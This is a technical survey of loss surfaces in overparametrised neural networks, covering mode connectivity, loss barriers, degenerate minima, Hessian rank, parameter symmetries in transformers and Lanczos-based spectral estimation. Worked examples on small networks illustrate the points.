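# Connected low-loss regions and flat directions in overparametrised neural networks

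## Loss surfaces, degenerate minima and connected sets

A neural network is a function with adjustable parameters, also called weights. Training adjusts them to bring the function's outputs close to known answers on a set of examples. A list of d parameters is a point in d-dimensional space, and the training loss, the network's average error on its training examples, gives every such point a height. These heights form the loss surface, and training moves the parameters downhill on it. Even a modest image classifier has hundreds of thousands of parameters, so nobody can look at the surface directly. Researchers learn about it by proving theorems and by taking measurements at chosen points or along chosen lines.

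Most networks in practical use are overparametrised, meaning that they have more parameters than they need to fit their training data. Such networks have many parameter settings with very low loss. The literature makes three claims about these settings that are easily confused, although any of them can hold while another fails. The local claim is that small steps in most directions from a trained network hardly change the loss. The global claim is that a continuous path of low loss connects one trained network to another. The third claim is that different minima have about the same loss.

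### Loss, gradient and curvature

Write θ for the list of parameters and f(x; θ) for the network's output on input x. With n training examples, each an input xᵢ and an answer yᵢ, the training loss is

L(θ) = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(yᵢ, f(xᵢ; θ)),

where ℓ measures the error on one example, for instance the squared difference. The gradient ∇L is the vector of first derivatives and points in the direction of steepest ascent. Gradient descent steps the other way, over and over: θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η∇L(θₜ), with a step size η that practitioners call the learning rate. The more practical variant, as Sun (2019) explains in *Optimization for deep learning*, is stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which replaces the full gradient with the gradient on one randomly chosen example or a small random batch. Because of that randomness, two runs from the same starting point can end in different places.

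A critical point is a point where the gradient is zero. *The Global Landscape of Neural Networks* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2020) gives the standard definitions of minima and saddles. A global minimum is a point where the loss is no higher than at any other point. A local minimum is a point where the loss is no higher than anywhere else in some neighbourhood, and it is strict if every other point there has higher loss. A local minimum is spurious if its loss is higher than that of a global minimum. A saddle is a critical point that is neither a local minimum nor a local maximum.

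The Hessian, the d-by-d matrix of second derivatives of the loss, describes the curvature of the loss surface. A small step of length ε from a critical point along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ changes the loss by about ½λε², so the surface bends up where λ is positive and down where it is negative. If λ is zero, the surface may or may not be flat in that direction. For example, x⁴ and a constant function both have zero second derivative at the origin, but only the constant function is flat. A minimum is degenerate when its Hessian has at least one zero eigenvalue. *Empirical Analysis of the Hessian of Over-Parametrized Neural Networks* (Sagun, Evci and colleagues, 2017) points out that proofs of convergence to minima commonly assume there are no zero eigenvalues, an assumption nobody had tested for neural networks.

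Calling the endpoint of practical training a "minimum" is imprecise, because the gradient there is small but not zero to machine precision, and some slightly negative Hessian eigenvalues remain even after long training. "Mode" is a more careful word for a parameter setting at which a training run ended with low loss.

### Connected sets and barriers

Degenerate minima can form a curve, a sheet or a set of higher dimension. Such a set is a manifold if, near each of its points, it looks like a piece of ordinary flat space of one fixed dimension. A circle is a manifold, but two crossing lines are not, because they don't look like a single line near the point where they cross.

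A set is path-connected if a continuous path inside the set joins any two of its points. The components of a set are its maximal path-connected subsets. There is also a weaker notion of connectedness, but Zhao, Dehmamy and colleagues (2025) note in *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* that the sets on which the two notions differ are mostly special constructions that are unlikely to arise in deep learning.

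The most important set here is the sublevel set, or low-loss region, which contains all θ with L(θ) ≤ c for a chosen threshold c. "The minima are connected" has several meanings, depending on c. Sun and colleagues take it to mean that the exact global minima form one connected set. Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues (2018) conjecture in *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape* that the region below some low threshold has a single component. In *Topology and Geometry of Half-Rectified Network Optimization*, Freeman and Bruna (2016) study the strongest version, which requires the region to be connected at every threshold. Experiments on trained networks bear mainly on the second version, because training does not reach exact minima.

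For two particular modes θA and θB, the usual measurement is the loss barrier. Take a path γ that starts at θA when α = 0 and reaches θB when α = 1. Its barrier is the highest loss on the path minus the mean loss of the endpoints:

B(γ) = max over α of L(γ(α)) − ½[L(θA) + L(θB)].

Two modes are mode connected if some path between them has a barrier near zero, and linearly mode connected if the straight line γ(α) = (1 − α)θA + αθB does. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) give this formula for classification error in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*. They evaluated 30 evenly spaced points on each line and counted anything under 2% as no barrier, a margin that allows for noise and matches the small rises other groups had found along curved paths. A grid of points can miss a narrow peak, so the measured barrier is a lower bound on the true barrier along that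 line.

Later papers vary the formula. Kiss, Muntag and colleagues (2026), in *BUMP*, apply it to the loss, for endpoints of roughly equal loss, and also describe an accuracy barrier, which compares the lowest accuracy on the line with the average accuracy at its ends. *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (2025) subtracts the weighted average (1 − α)L(θA) + αL(θB) at each point of the line instead of the plain mean. The two versions agree when the endpoints have equal loss but can differ a good deal when they don't. For example, if the loss falls linearly from 1 to 0 along the line, the plain mean gives a barrier of 0.5 even though the loss never rises, while the weighted average gives 0.

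Either way, the barrier measures only the worst point on the path. Kiss and colleagues reordered the neurons of one wide image classifier to match another's, then moved a tenth of the way along the line between the two networks. Test accuracy rose by about 0.18 percentage points on average before it fell towards the middle.

A barrier is also a property of a particular path between two networks. A single path with low loss throughout proves that two modes lie in the same low-loss region, but proving that they lie in separate regions requires ruling out every such path.

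### One hidden unit, then two

The smallest interesting case has one input, one hidden unit and one output, with no non-linearity. The network multiplies its input by a and then by b. Train it on a single example, input 1 and answer 1, with half the squared error as the loss:

L(a, b) = (ab − 1)²/2.

The network has two parameters and one example, so by that count it is overparametrised. The gradient, ((ab − 1)b, (ab − 1)a), vanishes at the origin and wherever ab = 1. The points where ab = 1 form a hyperbola with two branches, one where a and b are both positive and one where both are negative. The loss is zero on both branches.

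The Hessian of the loss ½(ab − 1)² has b² and a² on the diagonal and 2ab − 1 off it. On the hyperbola ab = 1, the off-diagonal entries equal 1, so the determinant is a²b² − 1 = 0 and the trace is a² + b². The eigenvalues are therefore 0 and a² + b², so every minimum is degenerate. The eigenvector for 0 is (a, −b), which is tangent to the curve, and the eigenvector for a² + b² is (b, a), which is perpendicular to it. *State-Dependent Lyapunov Analysis of Rank-1 Matrix Factorization* (2026) treats the same loss and gives the eigenvalues on the line a = b as 3s − 1 and 1 − s, where s = a². They are −1 and 1 at the origin, which is a saddle with loss ½, and 2 and 0 at the minimum (1, 1).

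The flat direction comes from a parameter symmetry. Multiplying a by any positive number and dividing b by the same number leaves the network's function unchanged, but it changes the curvature across the valley, which is 2 at (1, 1) and about 100 at (10, 0.1). *Product-Stability* (2026) gives the general rule for a loss of the form l(ab). At a minimum with product z, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian is l″(z)(a² + b²), which has no upper limit along the valley even though the loss is flat in that direction. Gradient descent with learning rate η will not settle at a minimum where this eigenvalue exceeds 2/η, even if it starts arbitrarily close by.

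Along any continuous path from (1, 1) on one branch to (−1, −1) on the other, a changes sign, so the path must pass through a point where a = 0 and the loss is ½. The loss along the straight line between these points, which passes through the origin, never exceeds ½, so the lowest possible barrier between the branches is exactly ½. Equivalently, the sublevel set has two components for every threshold below ½ and one for every threshold of ½ or more.

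Each branch of the curve is a path of zero loss, but a straight line between two points on the same branch leaves the curve. The midpoint of (2, ½) and (½, 2) is (1.25, 1.25), where ab = 1.5625 and the loss is about 0.16. These two minima are therefore mode connected but not linearly mode connected. The barrier on the straight line between (k, 1/k) and (1/k, k) grows without bound as k grows.

Add a second hidden unit. The output on input 1 is now a₁b₁ + a₂b₂, and the minima are the points where this sum equals 1. The old hyperbola survives as the part with a₂ = b₂ = 0. Set

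a = b = (cos t, sin t)

and let t run from 0 to π. At every moment a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ = cos²t + sin²t = 1, so the loss stays at zero. The path starts with the first unit at (1, 1) and ends with it at (−1, −1), with the second unit switched off both times. Halfway along, the first unit is at zero, where the smaller network would sit on its saddle, and the second unit does all the work.

This one path is enough to connect the whole set. From any minimum, we can remove the part of b perpendicular to a, which leaves the sum unchanged, then rescale a and b until they are the same vector of length 1, and rotate them. With a single unit the rotation is impossible, because the only vectors of length 1 are 1 and −1. With two units, the minima form a three-dimensional surface in four-dimensional space. Since the loss depends on the parameters only through one number, the Hessian at each minimum has three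 zero eigenvalues and one positive one.

Trager, Kohn and Bruna (2019) prove the general count for linear networks in *Pure and Spurious Critical Points*. Let r be the smallest layer width, including input and output, and let b be the number of hidden layers of width exactly r. The weight settings that produce a given matrix of rank r form 2ᵇ connected components, so they form a single component only if every hidden layer is wider than r. As in the example, widths 1-1-1 give two components and widths 1-2-1 give one. Adding parameters does not by itself reduce the number of components. Zhao and colleagues show that a linear network of l square layers, trained on invertible square input and output matrices, has 2ˡ⁻¹ components of minima at any width.

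### Why none of the claims implies another

The one-unit hyperbola has flat minima of exactly equal loss in two separate pieces, so neither flatness nor equal loss brings connectedness.

Flatness also does not guarantee that a minimum has low loss. Sun and colleagues give a single-neuron example with loss (1 − vφ(w))², where φ(z) = −(z − 1)²/8. Wherever w = 1, the output is 0 and the loss is 1. If v is also positive, a small change in v leaves the loss unchanged, while moving w in either direction makes the output negative and increases the loss. These points therefore form a half-line of flat local minima with loss 1, even though v = −8 and w = 2 give loss 0.

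For a low-loss region to be connected without having flat minima, the surface needs fine ripples. The function 0.01(1 − cos 100x) has a minimum with loss 0 and curvature 100 about every 0.063 units, separated by ridges only 0.02 high. With a loss tolerance of 0.02, these minima all lie in one connected region, but none is flat. The tolerance matters because a minimum whose Hessian eigenvalues are all positive is isolated, so a path of exactly minimal loss can run only through degenerate minima.

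The global minima can form a connected set even when other local minima have higher loss. For example, if a loss surface has two parallel straight troughs of different depth, the global minima form one connected line, and the floor of the shallower trough is a line of worse minima. The strongest version of connectedness requires the sublevel set to be connected at every threshold, and Freeman and Bruna prove that every strict local minimum is then global. A strict local minimum is an isolated point of the sublevel set at its own height, so if that set contains anything lower, it has at least two pieces. This argument does not cover flat stretches such as the half-line above. The converse also fails, since a surface can have several isolated minima, all at the same height.

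### From valleys to regions, 2014 to 2018

Minima were previously thought to lie in separate valleys. Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues (2018), in *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, give two observations behind this view: the number of local optima can grow exponentially with the number of parameters, and the loss is high on the straight line between two of them. Both are correct, but they don't imply that the minima are isolated. For example, two points on the same branch of the hyperbola are connected along that branch, even though the loss is higher on the straight line between them.

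Crisostomi (2026), in *Model Merging*, begins the change of view with Goodfellow and colleagues, who in 2014 measured the loss on the straight line from a network's starting point to its trained solution and found it close to convex. Around the same time, arguments from statistical physics suggested that most local minima have similar loss. Neither line of work addressed whether minima are connected. Freeman and Bruna put this question in terms of sublevel sets in 2016. A year later, Sagun and colleagues argued from the near-zero Hessian eigenvalues that describing minima as isolated basins might be misleading. They found no barrier on the straight line between a small-batch and a large-batch solution, which others had placed in different basins.

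In 2018 Draxler and colleagues and Garipov and colleagues independently found curved paths of nearly constant loss between networks trained from different random starts. But halfway along the straight line between two such networks, the test error of one standard image classifier reached 90%, which is chance level with ten classes. The plane through three independently trained networks shows three isolated valleys, much as the plane a₂ = b₂ = 0 shows two separate branches in the example above. In both cases the connection runs outside the plane. Both groups tested only a sample of trained networks, ten per architecture for Draxler and colleagues, so their results support a single region containing the networks that training finds, but they provide little evidence about low-loss points that training never visits. *Loss Surface Simplexes for Mode Connecting Volumes and Fast Ensembling* (Benton,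 Maddox and colleagues, 2021) extended this work from curves to low-loss regions of several dimensions that join many trained networks at once.

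## How many flat directions parameter counting and symmetry predict

The network with two hidden units has four parameters and is trained on one example, and its minima form a surface of dimension 4 − 1 = 3. The same subtraction works for much larger networks. Fitting n examples exactly imposes n equations on the d parameters, or nK equations if the network has K outputs. A network is overparametrised in this sense when d > nK, and we then expect its exact solutions to form a set of dimension d − nK. Parameter symmetries add flat directions that do not depend on the data.

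### Cooper's dimension theorem

In *The loss landscape of overparameterized neural networks*, Cooper (2018) proved the count for a network with one output, more parameters (d) than training examples (n) and a smooth activation function (the non-linearity that each neuron applies to its input). The proof assumes that the loss is the squared error and that no two training inputs are identical. The set of parameter settings with zero loss is then generically a smooth manifold of dimension d − n, though it may be empty. "Generically" means possibly after an arbitrarily small change to the training answers.

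The proof collects the n errors into one map,

H(θ) = (f(x₁; θ) − y₁, …, f(xₙ; θ) − yₙ),

so that the zero-loss set is the set where H = 0. If the gradients of the n errors are linearly independent at every such point, each equation removes exactly one dimension. Where the gradients are dependent the count can fail, but Sard's theorem, a standard result about smooth maps, implies that the values H takes at those bad points fill no volume. An arbitrarily small shift of the answers therefore avoids them.

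The one-unit network shows why the shift is needed. If the training answer is 0 instead of 1, the solutions of ab = 0 are two crossing lines, which do not form a manifold. Changing the answer to 0.001 turns them into a hyperbola, which has dimension 2 − 1 = 1, as the theorem predicts.

Cooper proves separately that a solution exists if the last hidden layer has at least n neurons and the activation is zero for negative inputs and increasing for positive ones. For 50,000 images, the theorem requires at least 50,000 neurons in that layer, far more than practical networks have. It also excludes the common activation ReLU, max(0, z), because of its corner at zero. However, the same argument works inside any region of parameter space where no neuron switches on or off on a training example.

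At a solution with independent gradients, the Hessian has n positive eigenvalues, d − n zero eigenvalues and no negative ones. Cooper (2020), in *The critical locus of overparameterized neural networks*, gives the version for K outputs, where d − nK eigenvalues are zero, and also considers other critical points. Suppose the last hidden layer has m ≥ n neurons. Each output depends linearly on m weights and a bias, and n examples impose at most n independent linear constraints on these m + 1 parameters. Every local minimum, whatever its loss, therefore has at least (m + 1 − n)K zero eigenvalues.

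With several training examples, some critical points that fit the data badly have more flat directions than a global minimum. In a single-output network with at least four layers of weights, Cooper finds critical points at which three weight matrices are zero and the network gives the same output for every input. The Hessian at these points has one positive eigenvalue and d − 1 zero eigenvalues.

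### The Gauss-Newton term and its rank

The Hessian gives a second way to count, which works at any parameter setting and for any loss that is convex in the network's output. For one example and one output, applying the chain rule twice gives

∇²ℓ = ℓ″ ∇f ∇fᵀ + ℓ′ ∇²f,

where ℓ′ and ℓ″ are derivatives with respect to the output. Averaged over the examples, the first part is the Gauss-Newton term G and the second is the residual term R. Since ℓ″ is never negative, neither are the eigenvalues of G. Each matrix ∇f ∇fᵀ has rank one, so G has rank at most n and, as Sagun and colleagues point out, at least d − n zero eigenvalues.

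For the loss ½(ab − 1)², G has diagonal entries b² and a² and off-diagonal entries ab, while R has zeros on the diagonal and off-diagonal entries ab − 1. R is zero on the hyperbola ab = 1, so the Hessian there equals G. The origin is a saddle where G is zero, so the Hessian's eigenvalues, −1 and 1, come entirely from R.

With K outputs, each example contributes a matrix JᵀAJ to the sum, where J is the K-by-d matrix of first derivatives of the outputs and A is the K-by-K matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the outputs. Classifiers usually train on the cross-entropy loss. The network produces K scores, called logits, which the softmax function converts into probabilities s₁, …, s_K. The loss is minus the logarithm of the correct class's probability. *Fast Gauss-Newton for Multiclass Cross-Entropy* (Korbit and Zanon, 2026) gives A = diag(s) − ssᵀ for this loss. Adding the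 same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so A has rank K − 1, and G has rank at most n(K − 1).

*The Full Spectrum of Deepnet Hessians at Scale* (Papyan, 2018) analyses the Hessian of VGG11, an image classifier with 28 million parameters. With 50,000 training images in 10 classes, the rank of G is at most 50,000 × 9 = 450,000, or 1.6% of the parameter count. More than 98% of the eigenvalues of G are therefore exactly zero, whatever the weights are.

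This does not make 98% of the Hessian's eigenvalues zero, because R has no such bound. Sagun and colleagues drop R near the end of training by assuming that the errors ℓ′ are uncorrelated with the second derivatives ∇²f. Papyan measured both terms and found that R was never negligible and sometimes the larger term.

The form of the loss may explain this. With squared error, ℓ′ goes to zero as the network fits the data while ℓ″ stays constant, so R fades while G does not. With cross-entropy, both terms share a factor in Korbit and Zanon's formulas, the total probability that the network assigns to the wrong classes. As that probability falls, the two terms shrink together, so R need not become small compared with G.

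The split of the Hessian into two terms also depends on which quantity the chain rule is applied to. Korbit and Zanon write the cross-entropy of one example as log(1 + eᵘ), where u is a single number that compares the wrong classes' logits with the correct one. Applying the chain rule to u instead of to the K logits gives a first term of rank at most n, which is 50,000 for VGG11, so over 99.8% of that term's eigenvalues are zero. The Hessian itself is unchanged, so the second term now contains the curvature removed from the first.

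A weaker statement holds for the full Hessian. At least 98% of its eigenvalues lie within the range of R's eigenvalues, because adding G to R can raise at most 450,000 eigenvalues above R's largest and can't push any below R's smallest. The width of that range has to be measured.

### A catalogue of parameter symmetries

A parameter symmetry leaves the output unchanged on every possible input, so no amount of training data removes it. *The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof* (2024) gives two standard cases for a network W₂σ(W₁x) whose activation σ acts on each neuron separately. The first is reordering the hidden neurons, which replaces W₁ with PW₁ and W₂ with W₂Pᵀ for a permutation matrix P. A layer of h neurons has h! orderings, but they are separate points, so this symmetry produces copies of a minimum and no flat direction. The second, for ReLU, is multiplying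 a neuron's incoming weights by α > 0 and dividing its outgoing weights by α. Because α varies continuously, each neuron contributes one flat direction. A square layer with h neurons has h² weights, so these h directions are a small share of the total.

Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, have larger continuous symmetries in their attention heads. A head multiplies each token's vector by a matrix W_Q to get a query and by W_K to get a key. The queries and keys affect the head's output only through their dot products. Replacing W_Q by W_Q M and W_K by W_K(M⁻¹)ᵀ preserves these products for any invertible matrix M (*Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, 2025). The head's value and output matrices have the same kind of symmetry.

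GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 12 heads, and each head works in 64 dimensions. Each M has 64² free entries, so the attention maps alone give

12 × 12 × 2 × 64² = 1,179,648

flat directions, about 1% of the parameters. van Nierop (2024), in *Transformer models are gauge invariant*, adds the rotations of the residual stream, the running vector that every layer reads from and writes to. All layers must share one rotation, which contributes another 293,761 directions. The total is 1.3% of the 117 million parameters that van Nierop counts for GPT-2 small, and it falls to 0.7% for GPT-2 XL and 0.3% for the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA.

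The LLaMA figure is too high because the model uses RoPE, which encodes a token's position by rotating pairs of coordinates in its query and key. Li and Shen (2026) note in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* that such encodings restrict the symmetry. M has to commute with all the rotations, so it can only rotate and rescale each pair. In a head of width 128, this leaves M with 128 free numbers instead of 16,384, and LLaMA's total drops from 201 million to about 118 million, under 0.2% of its parameters. According to *Your Query Is My Key* (2026), Wang and Wang have since characterised the full continuous symmetry group of standard transformers, including those with RoPE.

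Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, sort these symmetries by the component that permits them. GELU, the smooth activation used in GPT-2, allows only reordering; the normalisation RMSNorm allows any rotation; and a purely linear step allows any invertible map. Like Li and Shen, they use the symmetries to align separately trained networks.

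| Symmetry | Where it occurs | Flat directions |
|---|---|---|
| Reordering neurons or heads | Hidden layers, multi-head attention | None |
| Positive rescaling | ReLU neurons | 1 per neuron |
| Rescaling of the ungated branch | Gated feed-forward layers | 1 per hidden channel |
| Invertible query–key map | Attention head of width h | h², or h with RoPE |
| Invertible value–output map | Attention head of width h | h² |
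| Rotation of the residual stream | Transformer of width w with LayerNorm | (w − 1)(w − 2)/2, once per network |

Moving along a continuous symmetry never changes the loss, but the Hessian need not have a matching zero eigenvalue away from a critical point. In the one-unit example, the loss is constant along the curve ab = 4, which passes through (2, 2) in the direction (1, −1). The Hessian's eigenvalue in that direction is −3 because the curve bends away from its tangent, along which the loss falls.

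### Redundant neurons and linear networks

Spare neurons create further flat directions. If two neurons have the same incoming weights, only the sum of their outgoing weights matters, so one can increase as the other decreases by the same amount. If a neuron's outgoing weight is zero, its incoming weights can change without affecting the output. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) treats these cases separately from the generic symmetries, since they arise only when a network has more neurons than it needs to compute its function.

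*Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2021) describes the minima that extra neurons create in networks with one hidden layer. If a smaller network fits the data exactly and is unique up to reordering its neurons, adding h neurons turns its isolated minima into a connected union of flat subspaces, each of dimension at least h. For suitable smooth activations, these subspaces contain all the zero-loss points, even when the data cover the whole input space. Equation counting would predict no flat directions with infinitely many examples, so redundant neurons are a separate source of them.

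In linear networks, which have no activation function, the count is exact. Singh, Bachmann and Hofmann (2021), in *Analytic Insights into Structure and Rank of Neural Network Hessian Maps*, assume squared error and weight matrices of the highest possible rank. Let the inputs span m₀ dimensions, and let q be the smallest of m₀, K and the hidden widths. They prove that

rank G = q(m₀ + K − q).

This is also the number of free parameters in a K-by-m₀ matrix of rank q, and a linear network can only multiply its input by such a matrix.

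A linear network with 784 inputs, two hidden layers of 1,000 neurons and 10 outputs has 1,794,000 parameters, and G has rank 10 × 784 = 7,840. With 60,000 examples, counting one equation per output per example would allow a rank of up to 600,000. Most of those equations are redundant, because 784 linearly independent input vectors already determine a linear map.

Counting symmetries naively can instead overestimate the number of flat directions. The invertible maps on the two hidden layers have 2,000,000 free entries, more than the network has parameters, because many of those maps leave the weights unchanged. This overcounting doesn't occur in an attention head as long as the 64 columns of W_Q are linearly independent and so are those of the value matrix, since every M other than the identity then changes the matrix it multiplies.

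Singh and colleagues prove only an upper bound on the rank of the full Hessian. In their exact computations on small networks, the number of zero eigenvalues equalled the parameter count of a network with every layer narrowed by q. In the example, this gives 774 × 990 + 990 × 990 + 990 × 0 = 1,746,360, or 97% of the parameters, before any training. At the global minimum, the remaining errors are uncorrelated with the inputs, so R is zero and the share of zero eigenvalues rises to 99.6%.

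The Hessians of ReLU and tanh networks have many tiny eigenvalues where those of linear networks have exact zeros. Still, keeping only the number of eigenvectors given by the linear formula reproduced the Hessian of a small ReLU network, with hidden layers of 30 and 20 neurons, to within 0.002%. Singh and colleagues prove a much weaker result for ReLU networks. They guarantee one zero eigenvalue per active neuron at a minimum of a network with one hidden layer, the same number that rescaling already provides.

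Equations can be redundant in ReLU networks too. In *Flat oceans*, Lanzillotta and Hofmann (2026) trained a network with three hidden layers of 128 neurons on images of handwritten digits. They looked for changes to a single layer that leave all ten outputs unchanged on 10,000 training images. That makes 100,000 equations for about 67,000 parameters, so simple counting predicts no flat directions. Yet in the second and third layers, late in training, the number of flat directions was between 16% and 64% of the layer's parameter count.

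In the second layer, most flat directions exist because ReLU neurons output zero on some images. A neuron's incoming weights have to satisfy equations only for the images on which it is active. If those images span few dimensions, the weights can move in the other directions without changing the loss until the neuron becomes active on a new image. These directions are not symmetries, since moving along them can change the output on images outside the training set. In GELU networks, whose neurons never become completely inactive, Lanzillotta and Hofmann found no exactly flat directions of this kind but a similarly large set of nearly flat ones.

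### Where the counts fail

Language models commonly train on more tokens (words or pieces of words) than they have parameters, and predicting each token is a classification problem with tens of thousands of classes. For a model with 1 billion parameters, 20 billion training tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000, the bound n(K − 1) is about 10¹⁵. The rank cannot exceed the number of parameters, 10⁹, so the bound adds no information. Cooper's theorem does not help either, because the same opening words continue differently in different documents and no parameter setting predicts them all with certainty. Only the symmetries guarantee flat directions, and in the models above their number is about 1% of the parameter count or less. A larger share would have to come from redundancy, which nobody can calculate from the architecture alone.

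Under cross-entropy, the zero-loss set is empty even for small classifiers, because log(1 + eᵘ) is positive for every finite u. With log(1 + e^(−ab)) in place of the squared error in the one-unit example, the loss is still constant along each curve ab = c, but raising c always lowers it, so no finite a and b minimise it. Fixing the logits on all training examples still leaves d − nK dimensions of constant loss in the generic case, but moving off these level sets can always lower the loss further.

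Training runs do move down that slope. In an experiment on small photographs, *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021) tracks the margins of ten examples, meaning the amounts by which the network favours the correct answer. All ten margins are still rising at the end of training. The top eigenvalue of the Gauss-Newton term dips at that point, but it keeps rising if the factor ℓ″ is left out. Some flatness under cross-entropy therefore comes from confident predictions rather than from spare parameters.

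Weight decay, a common penalty (λ/2)‖θ‖² added to the training loss, removes many exact flat directions. It raises every eigenvalue of the Hessian at a given point by λ. In the one-unit example with 0 < λ < 1, the hyperbola of minima shrinks to two points, a = b = ±√(1 − λ), and the formerly flat direction has curvature 2λ. With two hidden units, the three-dimensional surface of minima shrinks to a circle, because rotating a and b together changes neither the output nor the penalty.

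Weight decay also reduces the number of flat directions inside attention heads. The penalty on W_Q and W_K stays the same if M is a rotation but generally changes if M stretches, which leaves 64 × 63/2 = 2,016 flat dimensions per map instead of 4,096. The total for attention in GPT-2 small therefore falls from 1.18 million to about 581,000. The rest acquire a curvature on the order of λ, which is often too small to distinguish from zero in a measured spectrum.

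## Measured Hessian spectra, from small networks to language models

The threshold below which a curvature looks like zero depends on the measurement method. The Hessian of the 28-million-parameter VGG11 has 7.8 × 10¹⁴ entries and would take about 3,000 terabytes to store, so computing its eigenvalues in the usual way is infeasible. Researchers instead estimate their distribution from a modest number of products of the Hessian with chosen vectors.

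### Multiplying by a matrix without storing it

From here on, write H for the Hessian. The product Hv is the rate at which the gradient changes as the parameters move in the direction v. A computer can find it exactly by differentiating the single number vᵀ∇L(θ). Barak Pearlmutter published this method in 1994, and it costs only a few gradient computations. The alternative is to compare the gradients at two nearby points:

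Hv ≈ [∇L(θ + εv) − ∇L(θ − εv)] / 2ε.

In *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, Granziol and Juarev (2026) use this second method for language models because it needs only ordinary gradient passes, which training software already spreads over many processors. The curvature changes between the two points if ε is too large, and rounding errors obscure the difference between the two nearly equal gradients if ε is too small. In 32-bit arithmetic, they put the best ε between 10⁻³ and 10⁻², with a typical error of 10⁻⁵. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, the best ε is about 0.1 and the error is about 10⁻².

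Multiplying H by each coordinate vector gives the full matrix, one column at a time. This is feasible for a network with 5,000 parameters, which needs 5,000 products, but not for VGG11, which needs 28 million.

### Stochastic Lanczos quadrature

The standard method for large networks compresses H into a small matrix whose eigenvalues are easy to compute. Ghorbani, Krishnan and Xiao (2019), in *An Investigation into Neural Net Optimization via Hessian Eigenvalue Density*, describe it in detail. It works as follows:

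1. Draw a random vector, the probe, and scale it to length 1. Call it q₁.
2. Compute z = Hq₁ and record α₁ = q₁ᵀz, the curvature along q₁.
3. Subtract from z its components along all the q vectors so far. Record the length β₁ of what remains, and divide by it to get q₂.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with q₂, q₃ and so on, for m steps in all.
5. Build an m-by-m matrix T with the α's on its diagonal, the β's directly above and below it, and zeros elsewhere. Such a matrix is called tridiagonal.
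6. Compute the eigenvalues of T, called nodes. Give each node a weight equal to the square of the first entry of its eigenvector.
7. Replace each node with a narrow bell curve of width σ, scaled by its weight, and add the curves up. Average the result over several probes.

The squared component of the random probe q₁ along any one eigenvector of H averages 1/d, so weighting each eigenvalue by the squared component along its eigenvector reproduces the spectrum on average. There are far too many of these d weights to compute, but the m nodes and their own weights closely approximate the weighted distribution. For every power p up to 2m − 1, the weighted average of the nodes' pth powers equals q₁ᵀHᵖq₁, the same value that all d eigenvalues would give. With m = 90, the first 179 moments match exactly.

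We can work through the steps by hand for the one-unit network with loss ½(ab − 1)². At the minimum (1, 1), all four entries of H are 1. Starting from the probe (1, 0), we get α₁ = 1, a remainder of (0, 1), β₁ = 1 and α₂ = 1. T therefore equals H, and its eigenvalues are 0 and 2, with weight ½ each. With two hidden units, H has three zero eigenvalues and one positive one. The procedure stops after two steps because H has only two distinct eigenvalues, and the node at zero gets an average weight of ¾. In general, a large group of equal eigenvalues appears as one node with a large weight.

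Ghorbani and colleagues tested the method on a network with 15,910 parameters, small enough for them to compute every eigenvalue. They used 90 steps, 10 probes and σ² = 10⁻⁵. The area under each density curve is 1, and the area between the estimated curve and the exact one, smoothed in the same way, was about 0.0012. Another method, based on fixed polynomials, failed badly with the same number of Hessian products. But for ResNet-18, an image classifier with 11 million parameters, a single probe took about half as long as training the network on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs.

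### Resolution near zero

Sampling error is rarely a problem. In a network with ten million parameters, a single probe estimates the share of eigenvalues in a well-separated group with a standard error of at most 0.02 percentage points, because the probe's components along millions of eigenvectors average out. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025) reports negligible differences between a language model's spectra computed from two different probes.

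Smoothing limits the resolution more severely. With σ² = 10⁻⁵, each bell curve is about 0.003 wide, so eigenvalues of 0 and 0.001 look almost the same. The curvature that weight decay adds to otherwise flat directions, about 5 × 10⁻⁴ at a typical strength, is also too small to distinguish from zero. A smaller σ requires more Lanczos steps because narrower curves are harder to approximate with polynomials.

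Large outliers make the estimate coarser, because Papyan rescales the whole spectrum to the interval from −1 to 1 before using 128 steps and a width of about 0.005. If the original eigenvalues run from 0 to 10, that width corresponds to 0.027 in the original units. Papyan therefore finds and removes the largest eigenvalues first, which allows a finer view of the rest. For eigenvalues spread over many powers of ten, Papyan instead estimates the density of their logarithms. This required 2,048 steps, and Papyan still attributes one apparent gap, between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴, to having run too few.

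Rounding errors also make the q vectors, which should stay perpendicular to one another, drift out of alignment. T then contains "ghosts", extra copies of eigenvalues already found. Re-orthogonalisation prevents this by subtracting from each new vector its components along all earlier ones, but it requires keeping every vector in memory. For 90 steps, that is 90 vectors, each as large as the network. Papyan keeps only three vectors and accepts the ghosts, having found in tests on artificial matrices that the estimated density still matched the true one.

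These limits matter less for outliers than for the bulk. Lanczos iteration finds the two ends of a spectrum first, so it can clearly identify a large isolated eigenvalue even when it can't determine how many of the others are exactly zero.

### Exact spectra of small networks

The two-part shape found repeatedly in later studies, a bulk of eigenvalues near zero and a few large positive outliers, first appeared in exact calculations. In *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning*, Sagun, Bottou and LeCun (2016) trained ReLU networks with 18, 74, 162, 282 and 434 parameters to separate two clouds of points centred at (1, 1) and (−1, −1). Two eigenvalues stood apart from the bulk, and enlarging the network only added eigenvalues at and around zero. The same shape appeared with squared error in place of cross-entropy. Widening the clouds until they overlapped made the two outliers grow by more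 than differences in random initialisation could explain.

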